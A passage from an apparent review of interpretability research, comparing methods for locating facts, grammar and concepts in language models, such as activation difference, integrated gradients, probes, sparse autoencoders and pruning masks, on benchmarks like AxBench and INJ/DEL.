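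BERT is small and fills in blanks, whereas most current language models predict the next word. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, compared eight ways of scoring neurons in two next-word models, GPT2-large and Llama-7B. They used trivia questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months, and kept only those for which the model already ranked the right answer among its top ten words. This left 1,350 questions for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. For each question, they set to zero the weights of the ten highest-scoring feed-forward neurons, out of about 184,000 in GPT2-large and 352,000 in Llama-7B. The table shows the average probability of the right answer afterwards.

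| Score used to choose the ten neurons | GPT2-large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Size of activation | 8.6% | 22.9% |
| Length of output vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| Activation × length | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| Answer's rank in the output vector (1/rank) | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Activation × 1/rank | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Log-probability from the neuron's contribution alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
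| Increase in probability | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Increase in log-probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |

Removing the most active neurons made the right answer more probable in both models. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that many of these neurons promote competing words. For Llama-7B, the other measures don't all agree with this increase, as the average log-probability of the right answer fell slightly, from −2.24 to −2.35. But by every measure, the most active neurons are far from the most important ones for the answer.

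Activation is still useful in combination with other information, such as the right answer's rank. To find this rank, the researchers translate a neuron's output vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary and see how high the right answer comes. The rank measures the direction in which the neuron pushes, regardless of whether it is active. Used alone, the rank lowers Llama-7B's probability to 18.1%, and multiplying it by activation lowers the probability to 13.0%. Gradient attribution also multiplies activation by a second quantity, the gradient.

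Yu and Ananiadou propose the score that performed best. It adds a neuron's contribution to the running state and computes the prediction as if no layers followed. This takes little compute but finds only neurons that affect the answer directly. In Llama-7B, these neurons are in the upper half of the network, and finding the earlier neurons that activate them requires a separate score. The comparison did not include integrated gradients or activation difference with a control set, so it is evidence against raw activation only.

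### Does a single fact have a fixed place?

Both studies assume that some small group of neurons matters for a given fact, but that group may differ from one prompt to the next. Activation-difference analysis depends on the group staying the same, because the method averages over many prompts.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the selection procedure of Dai and colleagues to grammar. In sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", the word "those" has to match a plural noun. The procedure selected one neuron in BERT for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those", and for none with "this" or "that". Setting this neuron to zero made plural words such as "several" less likely, but also "scattered", which is more common with plural nouns but can go with singular ones ("scattered rioting"). Niu and colleagues conclude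 that such neurons hold patterns of words that occur together, not knowledge.

Dai and colleagues expected their method to work for other kinds of knowledge, so it is a weak objection that grammar localises as well as facts do. The size of the effects is a stronger one. Editing the grammar neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between the right and wrong form. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons produced the desired answer in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. One possible reply is that the network stores facts redundantly. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) describes earlier work on "degenerate" knowledge neurons, where several neurons carry the same fact and removing one is not enough. But if so, a short list of neurons is incomplete.

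Niu and colleagues' figures also show that the small number of knowledge neurons per fact is partly a product of the procedure, because it depends heavily on the adjustable share in step 3. With the share at 70%, facts about a person's field of work had only 0.17 neurons each on average, and the share had to fall to about 51% to produce the required two to five. For another relation, more than ten neurons per fact passed at 70%.

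Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested the assumption behind step 3. They listed the neurons for each phrasing of a fact and calculated what share of them appeared for more than one phrasing. If that share was below a cut-off, they counted the fact as inconsistent. In LLaMA3-8b, 77% of facts were inconsistent under all three attribution methods they tried, compared with 42% in GPT-2. These percentages depend on the cut-off, but even the consistent facts had little overlap. With the method of Dai and colleagues, the average overlap in LLaMA3-8b was 16% for consistent facts and 3% for inconsistent ones.

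Erasing a fact gave a similar result. When Chen and colleagues erased the neurons for one phrasing of an inconsistent fact in LLaMA3-8b, the score for how well the change carried over to other phrasings was 0.04 out of 1. Erasing the neurons for all phrasings raised the score to 0.40 but also more than doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

Chen and colleagues keep the idea of knowledge neurons but propose that the neurons belong to the question as worded rather than to the fact, and that attention selects which ones become active. In support, they found that suppressing the strongest attention scores for a question lowered the activations of that question's neurons but barely changed the activations of the neurons for its rephrasings. If they are right, averaging over phrasings weakens the signal. A neuron whose activation rises by 3 on one phrasing in ten, and not at all on the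 rest, gets an activation difference of only 0.3.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, argue that no existing method localises single facts. They had GPT-4o reword 1,000 facts four times each and applied Dai and colleagues' method to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. The neurons it found for different wordings of the same fact overlapped by only 37.3% according to the paper's experimental section, or 27.5% according to its introduction.

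They also compared the selected neurons with random ones. Doubling the activations of the selected neurons raised the right answer's probability in 85.1% of cases, compared with 72.3% for random neurons. Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered the probability in 72.4% of cases, compared with 82.6% for random neurons. This is a serious result, but it counts only the direction of each change, so a fall of 0.1% counts as much as a fall of 50%. Dai and colleagues had measured the average size of the change, so both findings could be true.

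Huang and colleagues argue that general capabilities, unlike single facts, are localised. They split a set of maths problems in half and used each half to select neurons in Llama2-7B, and the two lists overlapped by 96%. But each of these lists is based on hundreds of problems, while each list for a single fact is based on one sentence, so the gap between 96% and 37% is weaker evidence of a difference between facts and capabilities than it seems. The high overlap could also come from the problems' shared format.

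Integrated gradients can fail in the same way as raw activation did in BERT. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied the method to the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small with 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each. Eight neurons were each in the top 20 for at least 16 prompts, and setting the top 20 to zero raised the right answer's probability by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh concludes that these neurons direct the prediction towards common function words and store no facts. The increase is unexpected, because setting a neuron with a positive score to zero should lower the probability. Either the ranking included neurons with large negative scores, or the neurons have a different effect together than they do individually. The experiment covers one layer of one small model, and Balogh leaves open whether the conclusion holds for BERT.

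Another possibility is that neurons are the wrong unit of analysis. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) selected neurons in Gemma-2 models for facts of five relations, then varied the share of those facts in the input from 0% to 100%. The neurons were clearly active even at 0%, and their average activation changed little as the share rose. By contrast, the latents of a sparse autoencoder became steadily more active. Ablating the latents also lowered the right answer's probability about 1.9 times as much as ablating neurons did.

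*The Knowledge Microscope* selected the most active latents without using a control set, and this worked much better than selecting neurons by raw activation. One likely reason is that most latents are inactive on most inputs, so fewer of them are active everywhere. The comparison is uneven, however, because the most effective latents represented the whole running state after a layer, while a neuron only adds to that state. Removing a few latents may therefore destroy much more than one fact.

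Researchers still use the method despite these doubts. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) applies Dai and colleagues' attribution score to find neurons linked to social bias. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) notes the unresolved objection that editing such neurons may work through more diffuse mechanisms.

### Neurons for entities

The most encouraging result for activation-based selection comes from a study that looked for people and places instead of facts. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, ran seven language models on varied prompts about each of 200 well-known entities, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded activations at the last token of the name, and used 399 generic prompts as a control. Their score for a neuron is

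z = (activation − control mean) / control standard deviation

score = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

where the mean and standard deviation of z are taken over the prompts about one entity. The mean of z is the activation difference in units of the control set's spread. Dividing by the standard deviation favours neurons that respond equally to every prompt about the entity. No gradients enter the score.

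In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron for 99% of the entities was in the first six layers. To test the neuron for Barack Obama, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by −3. The model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Multiplying by −3 is a harsher intervention than setting a neuron to zero, but general damage is unlikely to explain the drop, since the score for Trump did not change. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a similar test.

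In the reverse experiment, they replaced an entity's name in a question with "X", gave the model an average entity representation at that position, and activated that entity's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among its top five words 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated a different entity's neuron. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which inflates the result somewhat.

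This result is much better than raw activation's in BERT, but the improvement can't all be attributed to the control set, since the model, the token position and the kind of knowledge also differ. The causal effects were weaker in the other six models, and even in Qwen2.5-7B about a third of the selected neurons failed the test. The neurons that passed also affect many facts about one entity, so such a neuron could be necessary for recalling who Obama's spouse is without holding that fact.

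## Grammar in multilingual BERT: difference of means against trained probes

Yona and colleagues found neurons for people and places by comparing average activations. A trained classifier might have made better use of the same activations. Antverg and Belinkov compared the two approaches on grammar. They ranked units by difference of means (Probeless) and with two kinds of trained probe, then tested each ranking by predicting a grammatical attribute from the selected units and by shifting those units to change the model's choice of word. Probeless usually did worse on the first test and usually did better on the second.

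The main experiments use M-BERT, a version of BERT that handles many languages. In this study, "neurons" are the 768 dimensions of a word's representation at the output of a layer. Each dimension sums contributions from many feed-forward neurons and attention heads, so finding an important dimension does not show which of them contributed to it.

The words come from Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated sentences. Antverg and Belinkov studied 13 attributes, such as gender, number and tense, across nine languages and at layers 2, 7 and 12. Not every language marks every attribute, which left 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer.

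### Three rankings of the same dimensions

Let q(z) be the average representation of all words with the value z, such as feminine. Probeless gives dimension j the score

r_j = Σ |q_j(z) − q_j(z′)|

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. With two values, the ranking is by absolute activation difference. With three, the sum is always proportional to the gap between the highest and lowest averages, so the middle value has no effect on the score.

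The Linear ranking trains a linear classifier on all 768 dimensions and sorts the dimensions by the average absolute value of their weights. The Gaussian ranking assumes that activations follow a bell curve for each value of the attribute. It starts with the dimension that best predicts the attribute on its own, then repeatedly adds the one that most improves the prediction when combined with those already chosen.

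Both probes evaluate dimensions in combination, while Probeless evaluates each one separately. For example, suppose dimension A equals +1 for feminine words and −1 for masculine ones, plus some noise N unrelated to gender, and dimension B contains only N. Probeless gives A a difference of 2 and B a difference of 0. A linear classifier can compute A − B, which removes the noise and predicts gender perfectly. It therefore gives B a weight of the same size as A's, although B contains no information about gender.

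### Predicting the attribute

The first test gives a classifier only the top k dimensions of a ranking, with k up to 150, and measures how well it predicts the attribute. Earlier studies had tested each probe's ranking with the same probe, so a good result could come from either the ranking or the probe. Antverg and Belinkov paired both classifiers with all three rankings, their reversed versions and a random order.

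In almost half of the 156 combinations, every ranking did better than random order and random order did better than every reversed ranking, as expected. In the others, one classifier did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own best dimensions, so accuracy depended more on the classifier than on the dimensions. Some of the Gaussian classifier's accuracy also came from memorising words, since it did comparatively well when the researchers gave each word a random label.

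Holding the classifier fixed makes the rankings comparable. The Gaussian ranking was best for small sets of dimensions and the Linear ranking for large ones. Probeless usually did worse than both. One likely reason is that when ten dimensions carry nearly the same signal, Probeless ranks all ten highly, although the last nine add little to a prediction.

### Changing the word

The second test does not use a classifier. It changes the selected dimensions and lets M-BERT's remaining layers predict the word. To turn a word with value z into one with value z′, Antverg and Belinkov shift each selected dimension:

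new h_j = h_j + α_j × (q_j(z′) − q_j(z))

The coefficient α_j is 8 for the top-ranked dimension and falls to 0 at the bottom of the ranking. As before, a change counts as a success only if the word otherwise stays the same. The test covers English, Spanish and French, the languages for which the researchers had software to analyse the predicted words.

The table shows the success rate at the point where adding more dimensions stopped helping, with the number of dimensions in brackets.

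| | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 0.29 (50) | 0.25 (80) | 0.37 (50) |
| Spanish gender, layer 7 | 0.29 (50) | 0.31 (50) | 0.33 (30) |
| Spanish gender, layer 12 | 0.26 (130) | 0.16 (110) | 0.35 (60) |
| English tense, layer 2 | 0.39 (60) | 0.26 (150) | 0.38 (30) |
| English tense, layer 7 | 0.37 (50) | 0.34 (70) | 0.34 (30) |
| English tense, layer 12 | 0.51 (60) | 0.41 (120) | 0.46 (30) |

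Across all attributes and layers in this test, Probeless had the highest success rate in 19 of 24 cases and needed fewer dimensions than Linear in 20 of the 24. The main exception was English tense, where Linear did slightly better in all three layers but needed about twice as many dimensions.

Probeless has a smaller advantage in XLM-R, another multilingual model. It came first in 11 cases and Linear in eight, and they tied in five. Probeless did much worse on English tense there, with a success rate of 0.09 in layer 7, against 0.34 for Linear. In models trained on a single language, Probeless was again ahead in most cases, but not for French tense.

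However, this test favours Probeless, because the size of each shift depends on q_j(z′) − q_j(z), the same difference Probeless uses to rank dimensions. For an attribute with two values, no other set of the same number of dimensions can produce a larger total shift. A dimension like B in the example above would not move, because its two averages are equal. A fairer comparison would rescale the shifts so that every ranking moved the representation equally far.

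The larger shift may also explain some of the unintended errors. With 50 dimensions chosen by Probeless for Spanish gender in layer 2, M-BERT got 49% of the words wrong. It changed the gender as intended in 37% of the words and made some other error in 12%. The gap between all errors and intended ones was generally larger for Probeless than for the other rankings. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless also selects dimensions that the model uses for other attributes. That is plausible, but a larger shift could cause unintended errors even if the dimensions were well chosen.

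Some evidence suggests that the Probeless rankings are not arbitrary. In layer 7, Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 dimensions for number, compared with 13 expected by chance. Because Probeless does not standardise the dimensions, part of this overlap could come from dimensions whose values vary widely in any language. In XLM-R, the top 100 dimensions overlapped at least as much as expected by chance for every pair of attributes and languages. This is equally consistent with some dimensions varying widely and with some dimensions serving several attributes.

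### Why zeroing did almost nothing

Antverg and Belinkov also tried setting dimensions to zero. Zeroing the same 50 dimensions for Spanish gender caused errors on only 1% of words, and none of the errors changed a word's gender. In most cases, they could zero about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2 without affecting the output. When errors did appear, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and", and once 600 to 700 dimensions were zeroed, it produced meaningless punctuation. Some reversed rankings did better than the originals.

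The likely explanation is that many dimensions carry the same information. Suppose 200 dimensions each equal +1 for feminine words and −1 for masculine ones, and later layers add them up. A feminine word has a total of +200. Setting 50 of the dimensions to zero leaves +150, which still means feminine. Even giving those 50 their normal masculine value leaves +100. But if each moves by c times the gap between the two averages, the total becomes

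200 − 50 × 2 × c = 200 − 100c

which turns negative once c exceeds 2. The other 150 dimensions have not changed, but the shifted ones now outweigh them. The experiments fit this picture, since success rates were low when the largest coefficient was small.

M-BERT also had an easy task because the researchers did not hide the words. The model only had to reproduce a word in its input, and any dimension that identified that word could help.

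Zeroing alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the selected dimensions have nothing to do with gender. The successful shifts also need caution, because a coefficient of 8 moves a dimension from the masculine average to a point beyond the feminine average by seven times the distance between them. Later layers clearly respond to such extreme values, but this does not prove that they rely on the same dimensions when the values are normal.

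### Agreement between rankings

A ranking might be more trustworthy if other methods select the same units. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, compared six methods of ranking the 768 dimensions in layers of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R by their relevance to particular attributes, mainly parts of speech such as noun or adverb. Nobody knows the correct list of dimensions for "adverb", so they measured how much each method's top choices overlapped with a combined list of the other methods' top choices, which gave more weight to higher-ranked dimensions.

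Probeless had the highest average score for parts of speech in BERT, at 0.532. LCA, which is essentially Antverg and Belinkov's Linear ranking, scored 0.514, the Gaussian ranking 0.169, and a random selection 0.021. In one comparison, Probeless and LCA shared 66% of their top dimensions. LCA scored slightly higher than Probeless in BERT's first layer, but Probeless was steadier across layers. Between layers 6 and 12, LCA's score fell from 0.544 to 0.391, while Probeless's fell only from 0.550 to 0.515.

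Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods can form a "lobby" and raise each other's scores. Their own comparison may contain one, because LCA and another method, Lasso, both train a linear classifier with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and they share up to 64% of their choices. Any ranking that resembles one of them gains votes from both.

Agreement also has a more basic limit as evidence, because all six methods use the same activations and labels, and none uses the model's output. If adverbs in the data tended to appear late in the sentence, every method could select dimensions that respond to position. All six could also select a dimension that differs strongly between adverbs and other words but has no effect on the model's predictions.

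The same study shows that a classifier's accuracy reveals little about its inputs. A classifier identified parts of speech in BERT with 92% accuracy using either 30 dimensions from Probeless or 100 dimensions chosen at random.

### Wrong labels and misleading cues

The grammar experiments used labels that were assumed to be correct. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) deliberately corrupted the labels in 113 yes-or-no datasets, on subjects from historical figures to spam. They selected latents of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons, but used almost the same score. It was the absolute difference between a latent's average activations on the two classes at the last token. They then trained a classifier to predict the label from the 128 latents with the largest differences, and compared it with an ordinary linear classifier trained on Gemma-2-9B's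 full activations.

The researchers randomly flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels and kept the test labels clean. Averaged over the datasets, the latents gave no meaningful improvement at any noise level. The researchers had expected them to help, because a small set of meaningful inputs should make it harder for a classifier to learn errors.

This result does not show that wrong labels made the method select the wrong latents. The invented network's arithmetic suggests that the selection should be fairly robust. The calculation uses 1,024 training examples, as in the study's standard setting, split evenly between two classes. A latent that shifts by one standard deviation is ranked against about 16,000 unrelated latents under the same bell-curve assumptions. It almost always makes the top 128 with 30% of labels flipped, about 70% of the time with 40% flipped, and about one time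 in six with 45% flipped. Real latents are inactive on most inputs, so these figures are only a rough guide.

CoLA, a collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or not, gives more direct evidence because its labelling errors occurred naturally. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that appeared to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where its activation conflicted with the label really were ungrammatical. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict contradicted 25% of the labels. An earlier check with native speakers had found 13% disagreement.

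On the sentences with wrong labels, this single latent was more accurate than a classifier with 128 latents, which beat the ordinary linear classifier. A single latent has almost no capacity to learn the mistakes in its training labels. However, the outputs of the three language models may also be wrong, and the methods were about equally accurate across all sentences.

Comparing activations could identify the wrong feature even when the labels were correct. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, one of the latents with the largest activation differences separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers measured activations at the last token, which was more often a full stop in the ChatGPT texts and more often a space in the human texts. An ordinary linear classifier learned the same cue.

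Another latent identified sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all. The English data alone could not have shown whether the latent detected the idea of a living room or just the two English words.

### Detection in AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made the largest of these comparisons in *AxBench*. They tested 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in each of four layers, two from Gemma-2-2B and two from Gemma-2-9B. One of the existing methods they compared, DiffMean, uses the difference vector, which contains the activation differences of all dimensions, and scores a text by how far its activations point in that direction. For each concept, the researchers had 72 texts that express it and 72 that do not.

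They tested most methods on detecting the concept in new texts and on steering the model to write about it. A language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept, and the steering score combines the three ratings.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
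| SAE latent, chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen on the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | not tested |
| Gradient × activation | 0.246 | not tested |

DiffMean detected concepts as well as a trained probe did and far better than both gradient methods. But the gradients came from a separate classifier trained on the model's activations, so they measured what influenced that classifier, while Dai and colleagues had measured what influenced BERT's own answer. The result is therefore not evidence that activation difference locates knowledge better than attribution does. The gradient methods' scores are also oddly low. An AUC of 0.246 is far below 0.5, which means that texts with the concept usually got lower scores than texts without it. Reversing the sign would raise the AUC to 0.754.

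Counting words worked almost as well as DiffMean without using Gemma's activations. Vocabulary alone was enough to detect most of the concepts. Style may also have revealed them, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the training texts with the concept and Gemma wrote those without it. A detector can exploit such differences whether or not Gemma uses them.

A whole vector can also detect a concept well even when no single neuron stands out. Suppose 100 independent neurons each shift by 0.22 standard deviations when the concept is present. Each one alone has an AUC of 0.56, barely better than guessing, but their sum has an AUC of 0.94. The concept would be easy to read from the layer as a whole, but a list of the top five neurons would miss nearly all of it.

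Better detection did not always mean better steering. DiffMean and the linear probe were equally good detectors, but DiffMean's steering score was more than twice as high. Using the training texts to choose SAE latents greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. A probe may steer badly because it gives weight to dimensions like B in the invented example, which help to cancel noise but do not carry the concept. Changing those dimensions disturbs the model without making it write about the Golden Gate Bridge.

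None of these steering scores is high. Wu and colleagues got 0.894 by asking the model to include the concept. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the low scores for sparse autoencoders, arguing that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. That dispute does not affect the gap between DiffMean and the probe, which matches the result in M-BERT, where the best dimensions for predicting grammar were not the best for changing it. A high detection score shows that a layer contains information about the concept, at least in texts like those tested. It does not show whether later layers use that information, or which units they get it from.

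## Facts planted in known weights: how many does each method recover?

The experiments on M-BERT and Gemma had no known right answer to check a ranking against. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) created one for the INJ (short for "inject") benchmark in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* They made language models memorise new sentences using only a small, randomly chosen set of weights, then counted how many of the corresponding neurons each of five methods could find. One of the five scores neurons by activation but uses no control set, so it is similar to activation-difference analysis but not the same method.

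### Planting a definition

The sentences are 156 definitions of things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models are two versions of GPT2 and two of Pythia, an open model family from the research group EleutherAI. All four were trained on text published before 2021, so the definitions were new to them.

For each definition, Chang and colleagues took a fresh copy of the model and randomly chose 1% of its feed-forward output vectors from across all layers. They trained these vectors on the definition and froze everything else. They stopped once the average loss per token fell below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for each correct token. In a second version, they chose 0.1% of the vectors.

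Each output vector belongs to one neuron, so the planted neurons are those whose output vectors were trained. Planting 1% of GPT2-small's neurons gives about 369, and planting 0.1% of Pythia-6.9B's gives about 524. Each method selects a fixed share of the neurons in every layer, and recall is the share of planted neurons it selects. Selecting 1% of neurons at random gives a recall of 1%.

### The five scores

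- Activations: the average size of the neuron's activation over the tokens of the sentence, times the length of its output vector, or mean(|a_j|) × ‖v_j‖.
- Zero-out: the increase in the model's loss on the sentence when the neuron alone is zero. This is exhaustive ablation.
- Integrated gradients: the score that Dai and colleagues used, averaged over the tokens.
- Slimming: the final value of a learned mask. The method multiplies each neuron's activation by a mask m_j between 0 and 1, starting at 1, and trains the masks to minimise the loss on the sentence plus λ × Σ m_j. The second term pushes masks towards zero, so a mask stays high only if the model needs its neuron to reproduce the sentence.
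- Hard Concrete: a version of Slimming with random masks. During training, each mask takes random values that can be exactly 0 or 1, and the method learns the odds. The penalty depends on how many masks are likely to be above zero.

Slimming and Hard Concrete come from network pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller. Both are closely related to gradient attribution. When all masks are 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to m_j is a_j times the gradient with respect to a_j, summed over the tokens. Slimming's first step therefore uses exactly the gradient-attribution score with a baseline of zero. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for their mask-learning method. After one training step, its scores match a form of integrated gradients on average.

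The difference comes from the later steps, each of which recomputes the gradients after all the other masks have moved. Suppose two neurons supply the same information and either is enough. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, so Zero-out gives both a score of zero. Slimming lowers both masks only until the loss starts to rise, so at least one stays above zero.

### How many neurons each method found

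The table shows recall when each method names as large a share of neurons as the researchers planted.

| Score | GPT2-small, 1% planted | Pythia-6.9B, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5% | 46.4% |
| Slimming | 48.1% | 48.5% |
| Zero-out | 24.9% | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5% | 29.3% |
| Activations | 3.0% | 34.0% |
| Random choice | 1.0% | 0.1% |

In GPT2-small, the activation score found about 11 of the 369 planted neurons, compared with about 4 by chance. Hard Concrete found about 183, but it selected 369 neurons in total, so about half of them were wrong. Even a perfect method could not reach 100% recall, because each method must select the same number of neurons in every layer and the planted neurons are spread unevenly across layers. I estimate that this caps recall at about 93% in the first setting and 89% in the second.

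The pruning methods' advantage is unlikely to be luck. Across four models, two planting densities and three list lengths, Slimming beat integrated gradients significantly in all 24 comparisons, and Hard Concrete did so in 23. The GPT2-small results also hardly changed when Chang and colleagues planted the definitions in different neurons.

Longer lists recover more neurons but contain more mistakes. Chang and colleagues extended the data to 328 definitions and planted them in 0.1% of GPT2-small's neurons. Naming 0.5% of the neurons in each layer raised the activation score's recall from 11.1% to 52.7%, and Hard Concrete's from 58.3% to 94.6%. But because that list is five times as long as the set of planted neurons, at least 80% of it must be wrong, and about 89% of the activation score's list was.

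The running times weaken the case that only activation-based selection is fast enough to be practical. Scoring every neuron in Pythia-6.9B on one passage took about 0.3 seconds with the activation score, 12 seconds with Slimming, a minute with Hard Concrete, 43 minutes with integrated gradients and 8.5 hours with Zero-out. Slimming is therefore fast enough for hundreds of passages. However, the two pruning methods, Slimming and Hard Concrete, are sensitive to settings such as λ, and these timings do not include the search for good settings.

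### Why activations beat integrated gradients in Pythia-6.9B

The activation score did much worse than integrated gradients in GPT2-small and somewhat better in Pythia-6.9B. The two settings differ in both the model and the share of neurons planted. Chang and colleagues also ranked neurons across the whole model instead of within each layer, which lowers recall but makes it possible to separate the two factors.

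| Setting | Integrated gradients | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small, 1% planted | 10.3% | 2.5% |
| GPT2-small, 0.1% planted | 36.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT2-XL, 1% planted | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT2-XL, 0.1% planted | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B, 1% planted | 6.1% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-2.8B, 0.1% planted | 12.6% | 8.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B, 1% planted | 8.9% | 4.1% |
| Pythia-6.9B, 0.1% planted | 19.7% | 21.2% |

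Neither factor is enough by itself to put activations ahead. Integrated gradients stayed ahead in GPT2-small when only 0.1% was planted, and in Pythia-6.9B when 1% was. The reversal in Pythia-6.9B also held when each method named 0.5% of the neurons, with activations recovering 50.2% of the planted ones and integrated gradients 28.9%. In Pythia-2.8B, activations overtook integrated gradients at the same list length, by 40.5% to 21.9%.

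Chang and colleagues used 20 steps to approximate the integral and found no improvement when they tried up to 300, so a coarse approximation probably doesn't explain the result.

The length of the output vectors is a more promising explanation. With a tenth as many vectors to store the same sentence, each vector probably has to change more, and a large change usually makes a vector longer. The activation score multiplies by length, so it would rise even if the neuron's activation stayed the same. Chang and colleagues make the related suggestion that information is easier to find when it is concentrated in fewer weights. But length can't fully explain the recall, because the activation score still lagged far behind in GPT2-small at the lower density, with only about 37 planted vectors. Ranking the neurons by length alone, before and after planting, would show how much of the recall comes from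 length.

The good result in Pythia-6.9B may not hold for facts that a model learned in ordinary training. The same score failed Yu and Ananiadou's test on such facts in Llama-7B.

### What a control set could detect

The INJ benchmark trains only output vectors, which creates a problem for any method based on activity. I infer this problem from the benchmark's design, and Chang and colleagues do not report it.

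In the first layer, planting changes neither a neuron's input weights nor the running state that reaches it, so a planted neuron's activation on the definition does not change. For example, suppose such a neuron has an activation of 0.5 on both the definition and a control sentence, and an output vector of length 1. If training makes that vector four times as long, the activation score rises from 0.5 to 2, but the activation difference stays at zero.

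Other first-layer neurons will have large activation differences because they respond to words in the definition. But Chang and colleagues chose the planted neurons at random, so an activation-difference analysis of the first layer would do no better than chance at finding them.

Planted neurons in later layers could become more active. The trained vectors of earlier layers change the running state, and training may push it towards the input weights of these neurons because their outputs help produce the sentence. An activation difference could detect this increase, but the change in the running state also alters the activations of neurons that store nothing.

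Using the original model as the control would not solve the problem, because running the definition through both copies and subtracting the activations gives zero for every first-layer neuron, planted or not. With both copies available, comparing the weights would be simpler and would reveal every planted vector at once.

Multiplying the activation difference by the length of the output vector might recover some planted neurons, for the same reason that the activation score does. But a poor result for the plain difference would be weak evidence of how well it works after ordinary training. Ordinary training also adjusts input weights, so a neuron can learn to become active when "Ireland" and "capital" appear together, and activation-difference analysis is meant to detect this kind of change.

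The planted set is also an imperfect ground truth. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some trained vectors may contribute nothing to the memorised sentence. Under plain gradient descent, a vector's update is proportional to its neuron's activation, so the vector of a nearly inactive neuron would hardly change. A method that correctly leaves out this neuron still gets a lower recall score.

### Deleting memorised passages

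The second benchmark, DEL (for "delete"), uses passages that models memorised during ordinary training, such as the opening of Genesis and the list of zodiac signs. Chang and colleagues collected 105 passages for GPT2-XL and 505 for each of the two larger Pythia models. Given the beginning of a passage, the model predicted almost all of the remaining tokens correctly. They then set the highest-scoring neurons in every layer except the bottom one to zero and measured how many tokens the model still predicted correctly.

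The table shows how accuracy changes, in percentage points, after removing 0.5% of neurons. Each cell gives the change on the target passage, followed by the average change on the other memorised passages.

| Score | GPT2-XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.1 / −4.8 | −53.2 / −10.5 | −57.7 / −14.7 |
| Slimming | −57.8 / −6.4 | −45.1 / −7.0 | −48.7 / −11.3 |
| Zero-out | −46.1 / −4.8 | −25.9 / −2.5 | not run |
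| Integrated gradients | −40.8 / −3.4 | −30.3 / −2.1 | −32.3 / −4.9 |
| Activations | −29.5 / −4.7 | −25.5 / −6.1 | −26.8 / −8.1 |
| Random choice | −0.5 / −0.5 | −0.3 / −0.3 | −0.2 / −0.2 |

The activation score found neurons that matter, since removing them erased over a quarter of the target passage. But it was the least selective method in all three models. In Pythia-6.9B, the target lost 3.3 points for every point the other passages lost, compared with 6.6 for integrated gradients.

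Selectivity is easier to compare when two methods erase about the same amount. Removing the 0.1% of Pythia-6.9B's neurons selected by Hard Concrete caused a drop of 29.2 points on the target passage and 3.8 on the others. Removing five times as many neurons, selected by the activation score, erased slightly less of the target and did twice as much damage to the other passages. At this level of erasure, Hard Concrete was about as selective as integrated gradients in Pythia-6.9B and GPT2-XL, but not in Pythia-2.8B.

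This benchmark is biased towards Slimming and Hard Concrete because they look for the neurons whose removal it tests. The zeroing test for BERT also favours some methods in this way. The two pruning methods also came first on the INJ benchmark, which does not have this bias. Zero-out directly measures the effect of deleting one neuron at a time, but this predicted the effect of removing many neurons together less well than the learned masks did.

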